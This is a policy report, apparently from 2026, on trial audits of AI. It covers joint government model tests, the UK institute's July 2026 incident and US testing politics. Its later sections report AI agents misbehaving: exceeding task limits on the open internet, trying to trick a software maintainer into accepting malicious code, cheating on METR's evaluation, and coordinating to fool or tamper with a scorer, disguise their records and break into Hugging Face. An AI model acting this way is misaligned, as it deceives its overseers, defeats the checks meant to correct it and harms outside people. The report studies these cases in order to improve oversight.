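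Of the five pilots, the NRC's depended least on volunteers' goodwill, because it had legal authority over the plants and chose ones with varying records. Governments piloting AI oversight will often have to rely on volunteers, but they could at least ask one to act as an uncooperative host, as the British did.

### No Geiger counter for AI

Many of these lessons apply directly to AI, where an audit can also go wrong because the two sides define "facility" differently or the reports arrive late. The lessons about measurement apply less directly. Cobalt-60 gives off gamma rays at the same two energies everywhere, so British and Norwegian scientists could build separate detectors and expect the same result. Greco points out that international nuclear inspectors track only three materials, all radioactive, whereas chemical-weapons inspectors would have to detect a very large number of chemicals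 with a wide range of equipment.

AI auditors don't even have an agreed list of what to detect. No physical quantity corresponds to how dangerous a model is, and test results depend on the testers' methods, as the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game showed. Government AI institutes have begun to test models jointly, partly to work out common methods, but if two institutes got different results, they would have no physical reference, like a plate boundary, for checking which was wrong.

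AI models also change much faster than most of what these trials monitored. The NRC launched its new system about ten months after the pilot began, and the reactors hadn't changed in that time. Seismologists had worked on their network for 15 years before GSETT-2, and earthquakes hadn't changed either. During a pilot as long as the FDA's, an AI company would replace its best model many times, and a test that worked on the first model might not work on the last. Organisers could check for this by having the company switch to a newer model halfway through the pilot, without giving the auditors extra time to prepare.

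## What have trial tests by government AI bodies found?

The first time three government institutes tested the same AI model together, they got different results. In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9%, while the American team scored it at 96.4%.

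This was the first of three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The network mainly wanted to compare testing methods, not rate the models, so its reports describe the testers' mistakes in unusual detail.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore | Nine bodies, with some input from the US | The same nine bodies |
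| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed agents, two in each half of the exercise |
| Tasks | Maths, reading comprehension and multilingual questions | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, plus hacking tests | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks, plus 119 hacking puzzles |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |

### One model, three scores

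The teams had asked Llama to write out its reasoning before each answer, and they used software to extract the answer. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the maths scores differed because the teams extracted answers differently and set different limits on reply length. The software can mark a reply wrong if it reaches the limit before giving a final answer, even if the reasoning was sound. Once the teams had compared code and logs, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means the testers had caused about six in ten of the errors Singapore first recorded.

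A second disagreement, which was not caused by a bug, was over a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model makes things up. The British team scored Llama at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining their instructions. Their score is probably a better guide to what a skilled user could get from the model, and the British score to what a casual user would get. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability would normally want the higher figure. But if a law set a limit of 80 on such a test, the same model would be above or below it depending on who ran the test.

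The institutes partly fixed this problem in the next exercise, the February 2025 hacking tests, by agreeing on the prompts' wording beforehand and using the same software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time and made the evaluations more robust.

### When an AI model marks the answers

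Most of the work in February 2025 tested whether models' safeguards hold in languages other than English. Testers tried to get two models to help with crimes, breach someone's privacy, violate copyright or ignore their instructions. A third model, the AI judge, marked each response as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then marked the same responses. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the judge and the people disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the highest rate, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15%.

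A low disagreement rate can hide a high miss rate. On one set of 800 Japanese responses, people found 111 unacceptable, and the judge accepted 59 of those, a miss rate of 53%. But the judge never rejected a response that people had accepted, so the two disagreed about acceptability in only 7% of cases. The Japanese team thought the absence of false alarms made the judge promising as a screening tool. However, a low miss rate seems more important for screening, because people can correct false alarms when they review the flagged cases, but they never see the cases the screen misses.

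The judge's most common mistake was to accept a harmful response because it began with a warning. It could also miss obvious leaks. One French prompt told a model to keep the password "Delta012" secret and then asked for it. The model replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge decided that the secret was safe, even though the reply contained the password.

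The human annotators weren't a perfect standard either. Four Korean annotators often disagreed with one another, and the same annotator sometimes reached a different verdict on a second look. Telugu had only one annotator. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have pulled them towards agreement. In the third exercise, the organisers moved these verdicts to a separate sheet. This was an improvement, but the test still wasn't fully blind because annotators could consult the sheet.

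That exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and used two AI judges instead of one. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The models and tasks had changed since February, so agents may not account for the whole increase in disagreement. But agents are harder to mark, because the judge has to follow a series of actions. When some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed them for starting, while some judges passed them because they hadn't finished.

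Seah and colleagues conclude that AI judges tend to be too lenient, but in Japan's English tests of one agent, the judge was too lenient on one kind of task and too strict on another. People passed 49% of the agent's responses to openly malicious requests, while the AI judge passed 66%. When a malicious instruction was hidden in material that the agent had to read for a harmless job, people passed 66% of its responses and the judge only 26%. Because these errors partly cancel out, the judge's overall pass rate could look about right while many of its verdicts were wrong.

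The disagreement rate depends on whether it includes cases that the human annotators couldn't classify. The main results leave these cases out and give 41% as the highest rate for any language. Australia reported higher rates for the weaker judge in Mandarin, where it disagreed with people on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leak tasks. Australia attributed the higher figure for leaks partly to unclassifiable cases, so a different way of counting probably explains at least some of the gap between its figures and the main results.

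Hall and Thompson's results with agents' logs suggest that today's models are better judges, so rejecting AI judges now because of percentages from 2025 would be a mistake.

### Safe, or just bad at Telugu?

In February 2025, people judged an average of 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in languages other than English, but some gaps were large. For example, attacks that tried to make one model ignore its instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English.

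The agents did much worse in July. Depending on the language, the better one passed between 33% and 57% of the fraud and leak tasks, and the other passed between 14% and 35%. Overall, the agents did only slightly better in English than in other languages. In Telugu, the better agent's pass rate was about 25 percentage points lower than in English.

These comparisons are difficult to interpret because a model that doesn't understand a request may look safe. One French prompt in February told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it an encoded question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model decoded this as a question about the world's largest country. This counted as an acceptable response, although the model had tried to do what it was asked and failed.

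Canada's annotators saw the same effect in Farsi in July. Agents often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it because they struggled with the tools. The annotators expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improve. A government that relied on the Farsi scores might mistake this trouble with tools for safety, though the next model won't have that trouble.

In other cases, incompetence made an agent look unsafe. Under the July scoring rules, an agent failed a harmless task if it couldn't operate its tools. Such technical failures affected 14% of the better agent's leak tasks in Telugu, compared with about 1% in English. The French team concluded that a single pass rate covering malicious requests, hidden instructions and harmless jobs is extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended reporting each separately. That is a sensible minimum, and counting technical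 failures separately would also help.

### Which settings changed the hacking scores?

The other half of the July exercise tested the method more directly. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two agents, Model E and Model F, 40 puzzles from Cybench and 79 from the easier Intercode, both public benchmarks. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into or decode something to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents attempted every puzzle ten times, and the testers varied one setting at a time.

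Prompt wording made less difference than the 2024 results might have suggested. On Intercode, Model E solved 67.5% of tasks with the ordinary prompt and 62% when the prompt added instructions on how to reason. Model F's score fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with a prompt that included a worked example. A statistical analysis of the combined results found no significant effect from changing the prompt.

The testers also doubled the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but Model E solved hardly any more Cybench puzzles. It had used up its original 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, mostly by repeating itself. Without this check, the testers could easily have concluded that the limit caused those failures and that Model E was more capable than its score indicated.

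Taking away one of the agents' two main programming tools had only a modest effect, because the agents found ways to run the same commands through the other. The agents were also inconsistent. Model F solved 57% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so for 49%. Testers who gave each agent only one attempt would therefore have had a very unreliable picture of which puzzles it could solve.

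In the report's detailed analysis, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F's changed little. The report's list of key findings gives these results the other way round, and UK AISI's summary repeats this version. Several separate analyses in the report point to Model E as the affected model, so somebody probably switched the labels. The mistake did no harm because the models were anonymous, but in a regulator's report on two named companies, it could have led readers to blame the wrong one.

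### From a broken machine to a bad score

Task 7 on Intercode shows how a faulty test machine can produce a misleading score. The agent tried to download a file from the internet, but its machine failed to look up the website's numerical address. Without the file, the agent didn't find the flag. The scoring software only checks for the right flag, so it recorded the same failure as it would for an agent that had the file but couldn't solve the puzzle.

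The two agents each failed all ten attempts at Task 7. Even twenty failures are weak evidence that the puzzle was beyond them if the same fault affected every attempt. The analysts discovered the problem by searching the logs for error messages. They then opened the file in an ordinary web browser and found it was still online, so the test machine was probably to blame.

Task 79 had a simpler fault. Its instructions referred to "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. Some agents evidently coped with it, so the score partly measured how well they handled a wrong filename.

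A search for error messages linked such faults to 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. That difference could affect which agent looks better. In the prompt comparison, which used a slightly higher temperature, Model F scored 56.5% and Model E scored 67.5%. If every failed attempt linked to a fault had succeeded, Model F would have scored about 74% and Model E about 72%. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, because the agents would have failed many of those attempts anyway, but the testers can't say how much smaller without repairing the machines and repeating the test.

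An AI scan of the logs also flagged failed internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 puzzles that the agents usually failed, and in very few of those they usually solved. Some puzzles may have seemed hard only because the machine was offline. Alternatively, the agents may have looked for help online more often when they were already stuck.

Seah and colleagues suggest that more capable agents would have worked around many of these faults. That might make the score fairer, but it creates another danger. In the UK institute's July 2026 incident, faulty instructions led some agents to think they had to exceed their limits. Organisers could catch many faults beforehand by having a person solve every puzzle on the same machine the agents will use.

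### Testing products instead of models

In its pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which began in 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested finished applications rather than the models inside them. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a trial in which five organisations submitted seven applications, covering three scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder.

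The pilot had three levels of testing. According to MeriTalk, model testing checked whether an application could do what its makers claimed, red teaming deliberately put it under stress, and field testing examined how people used it in ordinary conditions. This design is good because it can show whether cheap laboratory tests predict the problems users will have. But the pilot covered only seven applications across three scenarios, which is far too few to establish that they usually do.

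NIST's assessors labelled the conversations and gave the testers questionnaires. They combined the results in "measurement trees", which summarise many separate measurements. NIST (2025) considers the technique very promising, partly because evaluators can customise it. That flexibility is also a risk, since evaluators could change which application looks best by changing how the measurements are combined. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

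Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot also examined AI in use, by pairing firms that deploy AI with outside testers. This arrangement was closer to a commercial audit than the joint exercises were, because each tester had to work with a particular firm and its product.

### The problems that came back

Between exercises, the network fixed problems the organisers could settle by making a decision, such as which prompts to use or where to put the judge's verdicts. It had more trouble with problems that took time or required people to agree on what counts as safe.

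Vij and colleagues recommended running each test several times in every language. The fraud and leak tests in July 2025 still used a single run for each model and language, even though the hacking tests showed how much results can vary between runs. The annotators had also asked for clearer rules on borderline cases, but in July they were still unsure whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, or whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

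In February, literal translation changed the meaning of some prompts. In Malay, for example, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it. Translation was harder by July because the teams also had to translate parts of the agents' tools. If a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent couldn't find the person and failed for a reason unrelated to safety.

The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which follows from the trouble with AI judges. It also covers how to find and fix faults in an evaluation. But it leaves out tests of agents, which the network had found hardest a year earlier.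 UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

### Scores that nobody had a reason to fight

The models in these exercises are now far behind the best available, and a few of the agents' failures may already be irrelevant. Newer agents are less likely to get stuck repeating a command. They are also more likely to notice that a test is artificial, which some of the 2025 agents already did.

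The exercises barely tested whether the institutes could get access from developers. The first two used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the institutes didn't need a developer's cooperation. They never had to negotiate for an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

The results also carried no consequences. The network didn't say which model earned which score in the language tests, and it warned that the February results shouldn't be used to decide whether a system was unsafe or ready for release. When the maths scores differed in 2024, the three teams shared their code and logs and found the cause together. A company whose release could be delayed by the same gap might refuse to share its logs, or insist on the prompt that made its model look least dangerous.

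## What happened as the safety institutes grew from small, voluntary beginnings?

The first joint exercises used models that anyone could download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), however, built most of its reputation by testing unreleased models, which it can do only if the companies agree. Its American counterpart started on the same terms. Neither government planned its institute as a pilot, but both institutes were small at first, depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and couldn't stop a release. Their history shows what people can learn from a long pilot that wasn't designed to answer a particular question.

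### Two dozen researchers and no powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched AISI (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) at a summit in November 2023. A few months later it had two dozen researchers, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said its purpose was to build up evidence about advanced AI so that progress wouldn't catch the UK and the world off guard. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) explains that AISI was not a regulator and that developers would still decide what to release.

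Companies cooperated from early on. By May 2024 AISI had tested one frontier model before its release and had reported "real engagement" from the leading developers. It had also agreed to test models with the US institute, and by the end of the year the two had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes a "pilot approach" with three tiers of testing. The first was quick automated tests, which took a week or two, including the write-up. A worrying result triggered another week or two of testing with more human effort. If those results were also worrying, experts could spend several more weeks on the model. AISI sensibly cautioned that it didn't know how often the quick tests would miss something the slower ones would catch, and that it thought the science was too young to certify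 any model as safe. The tiers determined how thoroughly AISI tested a model, but they didn't cover how securely it confined one, which was the source of its trouble in 2026.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026 compared a new simulated computer network with one that AISI already used. Agents built on seven models had to find a protected piece of data. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close.

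The figure of 19 overstates how many separate things went wrong, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The clean records of the other five models are also less reassuring than they look, because those models shared only 44 runs. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 (in nine of its 43 runs) would have about a one in eight chance of completing nine runs without incident.

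Agents began acting outside their task on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. That was a good response time once the team had noticed the problem, but by then agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days.

AISI named several causes, and most of them have a matching repair.

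| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Agents had open access to the internet | Staff must justify internet access for each test, and finer controls limit it |
| No monitoring designed to watch the test live | Real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task |
| Some tasks had faulty instructions | Extra checks that a task is correctly specified and solvable as intended |
| AISI hadn't revisited its judgement of the risk as models improved | Tests that assume a capable model may exceed its task, with limits set in advance |

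The faulty instructions don't explain everything, since some agents exceeded their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI also says that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because models trained to behave well hadn't seemed to need that instruction. None of the repairs in the table relies on it, which is wise. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected.

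AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Real attackers can go online, so a test without the internet might underestimate what a model could help them do. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says its mistake was to rely on that judgement for too long.

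AISI had some reason to reconsider. In March 2026 it published a test of whether agents can break out of a sealed test environment. In April it put an agent inside one of its own sealed environments, and despite some countermeasures the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. On 21 July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Agents took the first unsanctioned actions four days later.

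These trials were useful, but the first two examined a different danger, that an agent might escape from its enclosure or learn about its surroundings. In July no agent had to escape, because AISI had deliberately left internet access open. The report on cheating was more relevant because it showed that models broke the rules of AISI's tests, but apparently nothing required anyone to reconsider internet access after such a finding.

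### The pause and the restart

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made all three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. The interruption had lasted about nine weeks.

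The three promises served as conditions for the restart, and few oversight bodies have ever set such conditions for themselves. They were fairly weak, though, because each was something for AISI to build or review, and AISI judged for itself whether it had done so. A stricter condition would have required a result, for example that the new monitoring catch every one of several dozen staged violations. AISI may well have run tests like this, but its public conditions didn't require them. In August it also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the restart didn't depend on METR's findings.

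AISI has since begun to study the same kind of misbehaviour in simulations that involve no real people. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than the company's previous models. Running such simulations before July would have been a much safer way for AISI to discover the problem. The result suggests that evaluators can't just wait for models to become better behaved.

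AISI published its incident report within a week of the discovery, partly so that other evaluators could learn from it. At least one still seems to have run into similar trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during tests by an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs. The agents didn't reach any private data. AISI could warn other evaluators but had no authority to make them change how they test.

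### Seventeen days without new models

By the time AISI had repaired its tests, its problem was getting models to test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still consider AISI highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. For almost three years, then, the lack of legal power had done little visible damage.

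On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing American models before release, unless US officials had tested those models first and still left the British institute enough time.

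Accounts differ on whether this was an order or a request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that Anthropic then restricted access to another model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly calls it a request, and so does The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If it was only a request, AISI's position was even weaker, because Washington didn't need a legal order to interrupt an arrangement that had worked for years.

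The Trump administration backed down by 11 October, after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time since Politico's report. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because Kelly describes the September release as the second that Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month.

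A British law requiring access might not have prevented this. The companies are American, so they would have had to choose between obeying British law and following their own government's wishes, and they might not have chosen Britain. A law would at least make refusing access costly for a company that wants to sell its models in the UK.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access. It could help British audit firms become trusted suppliers, maintain the testing software that several other institutes already use, and research how to verify what AI agents have done. These are good uses of its staff, and another government couldn't easily cut them off. But they don't replace early testing, because an evaluator who first sees a dangerous model on release day can only describe a risk the public already faces.

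### The US centre becomes CAISSI

The American institute began under President Biden, when leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Brundage and colleagues estimated that auditing one frontier company over several months costs $1 million or more, so CAISSI's whole budget would pay for at most ten such audits.

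The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as acting director.

The centre has also become much less open. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The halt may not have been complete at first, because in July AISI's website carried a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's own reports had stopped.

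In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

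Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official also cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. These are serious arguments, since a centre with $10 million and no permanent director gains little by keeping its distance from the White House. A finding about a dangerous model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the people making decisions about AI are in the White House.

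AISI's experience gives the argument some support. A prime minister launched AISI, it sits inside a government department, and its budget is about eight times CAISSI's. Yet it published a detailed account of its own failure, so being close to ministers doesn't have to make an institute timid.

The American record is less encouraging so far. White House officials may have started helping to manage the centre in April. Since then, it has lost two directors and stopped publishing its research, and in November its budget was still $10 million. That doesn't prove the White House caused the decline. But critics told the Associated Press they fear officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry, and outsiders have no good way to check for this while the centre publishes nothing.

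Cairncross's role creates another difficulty. His office asked companies to withhold models from the UK's AISI, so he would supervise the American testers while also deciding which governments may test a model. If the American testers missed something, it might suit him that AISI had not tested the model yet.

### A classified test with one judge

The administration has meanwhile built a new system for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and officials finished the resulting framework by its August deadline. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that the government invites companies to take part but can't compel them.

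The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a process in which a small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests and sets a classified threshold. Any model that scores above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get it before everyone else. AISI estimated in 2024 that its deepest tests take several weeks, so 30 days would leave little time to repeat a test that went wrong.

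The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US systems, sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. It also criticises the lack of criteria for choosing trusted partners.

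Having one agency write and apply a standard isn't unusual. The NRC designed its own system for rating nuclear plants and then rated the plants with it, but it published its criteria in advance and let a panel that included a critic review the results. The objection is much stronger when the test is classified, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a threshold was in the right place.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would examine, which would solve the usual problem of auditors depending on their clients. They still wouldn't be fully independent, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and so would be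 less free to disagree with the NSA than with OpenAI.

Even the unclassified parts of the system are hard to find out about. In August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House hadn't disclosed the framework, its metrics or when companies would start using it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had decided not to release the document at all.

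*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies for information about the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents.

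Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published questions, and a list of the hacking skills that most worry the NSA would interest attackers. It is harder to see why the government couldn't publish how many models it has tested, how long the tests took or how often two testers reached the same result.

### What a planned trial would have found

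AISI's lack of live monitoring would have been easy to expose. A staff member could have made a test machine contact a harmless website that AISI owned, without warning the people running the evaluation, and timed how long they took to notice. Like a fire drill, this exercise needs no insight into how AI agents misbehave, and any organisation that runs risky experiments could think of it. Having a person attempt each task beforehand would probably also have caught the faulty instructions.

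A trial could, however, have made the outdated risk judgement worse. If AISI had rehearsed with the models of 2024 or 2025, the agents would probably have stayed within their task, and the good result might have become an argument for leaving their internet access open. The trial would have helped only if AISI had repeated it with each stronger model. AISI's tiers already made a jump in ability the trigger for deeper testing, and the same jump could have led automatically to tighter confinement.

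Anyone could learn in 2024 that AISI had no power over companies, so discovering its dependence on goodwill didn't require a trial. But a tabletop exercise could have helped AISI prepare. Officials could have spent an afternoon on an invented case in which a foreign government tells two companies to stop sharing models. They would have had to decide who should call Washington, which tests could wait and whether AISI should warn the public that it hadn't seen a new model. Narayan's lobbying eventually worked, but more than two weeks is a long time when companies release new models every few months.

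No technical trial would have predicted what happened to the American centre. Its joint tests with AISI in late 2024 showed that two governments could examine a model together before its release, but not whether a later administration would keep the centre's director or let the centre publish. Legal protections, such as a fixed term for the director and a deadline for publishing results, would have helped more than a pilot, although Congress would have had to pass them before anyone saw a need for them.

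The NSA's tests are still new enough to pilot properly. The government could give the same model to two cleared teams, keep each from seeing the other's verdict, and compare the results. It could also include older models whose hacking abilities are well known, without telling the teams, to check whether the threshold classifies them correctly. Everything except the scores could stay classified. Companies and the public might learn, for example, that two teams using the same secret test disagreed about one model in four, without seeing the questions.

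## What have the first outside examinations of frontier AI companies shown?

Government institutes have mostly tested models, but a few outsiders have also examined the companies that build them, by critiquing their safety arguments, reading their agents' logs or questioning their staff. The companies agreed to all of these examinations. Nobody planned them as a series, but each was a trial of a different way to audit an AI company.

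### Rivals and reviewers in 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, after relaxing some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but thought o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models overall.

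A rival company has expertise that most auditors lack, and it doesn't depend on fees from the company it examines. It gains commercially if the other company does badly, but when two rivals examine each other, either can retaliate, so both might go easy. The published results contain criticism and praise in both directions, which is mildly reassuring. A more basic weakness is that the scores weren't a fair comparison, because each company chose its own tests and had developed them while studying its own models. The exchange also covered only models that customers could already use, so it tested methods of measurement but hardly tested arrangements for access.

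Anthropic tried another method that autumn. In a pilot sabotage risk report, it argued that its deployed models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

This arrangement saves the reviewer a lot of time, because the company gathers the evidence and commits to a claim that others can challenge. But the company also decides what goes in the file, much as Boeing decided what to tell the FAA, and a reviewer can find a weak argument more easily than a missing fact.

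### A model that cheated on its test

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the model, its raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's four-company pilot earlier in the year. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if the cheating is left out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it published all three figures and didn't regard any of them as robust. Readers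 given only the 11-hour figure couldn't have seen how much the estimate depended on how cheating was counted.

METR also thought OpenAI would probably catch worse misbehaviour, because the model's misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught some of it. But the misbehaviour that people caught is poor evidence about any they missed. METR partly recognised this, warning that a traditional evaluation before release can't confirm whether models are learning to evade the monitors, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

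The terms of the evaluation were weak too. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, and the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only about confidentiality, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, but defended it as a way to develop the mechanics without the friction of a formal relationship. That is reasonable for an early pilot, but trials eventually have to include this friction because an audit regime will involve much of it.

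### The break-in at Hugging Face

Less than two weeks after METR published that evaluation, an episode began that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the episode. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, published a summary under the same title.

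OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On 8 July one agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board on an internal server. More than 50 agents posted there within hours. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task without solving it.

The agents then mistakenly concluded from reading about ExploitGym that the automated scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. So they tried to fool the scorer, tamper with it or make their own records look honest, and some deliberately ended their runs to gather information for the others. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and later designed a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board between 7 and 13 July joined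 the attack.

The investigation found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that the most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's, had said they broke in to steal answers. Their effort was pointless, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, because the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. A company that believed the early coverage might have locked up its answer keys without addressing the real motive.

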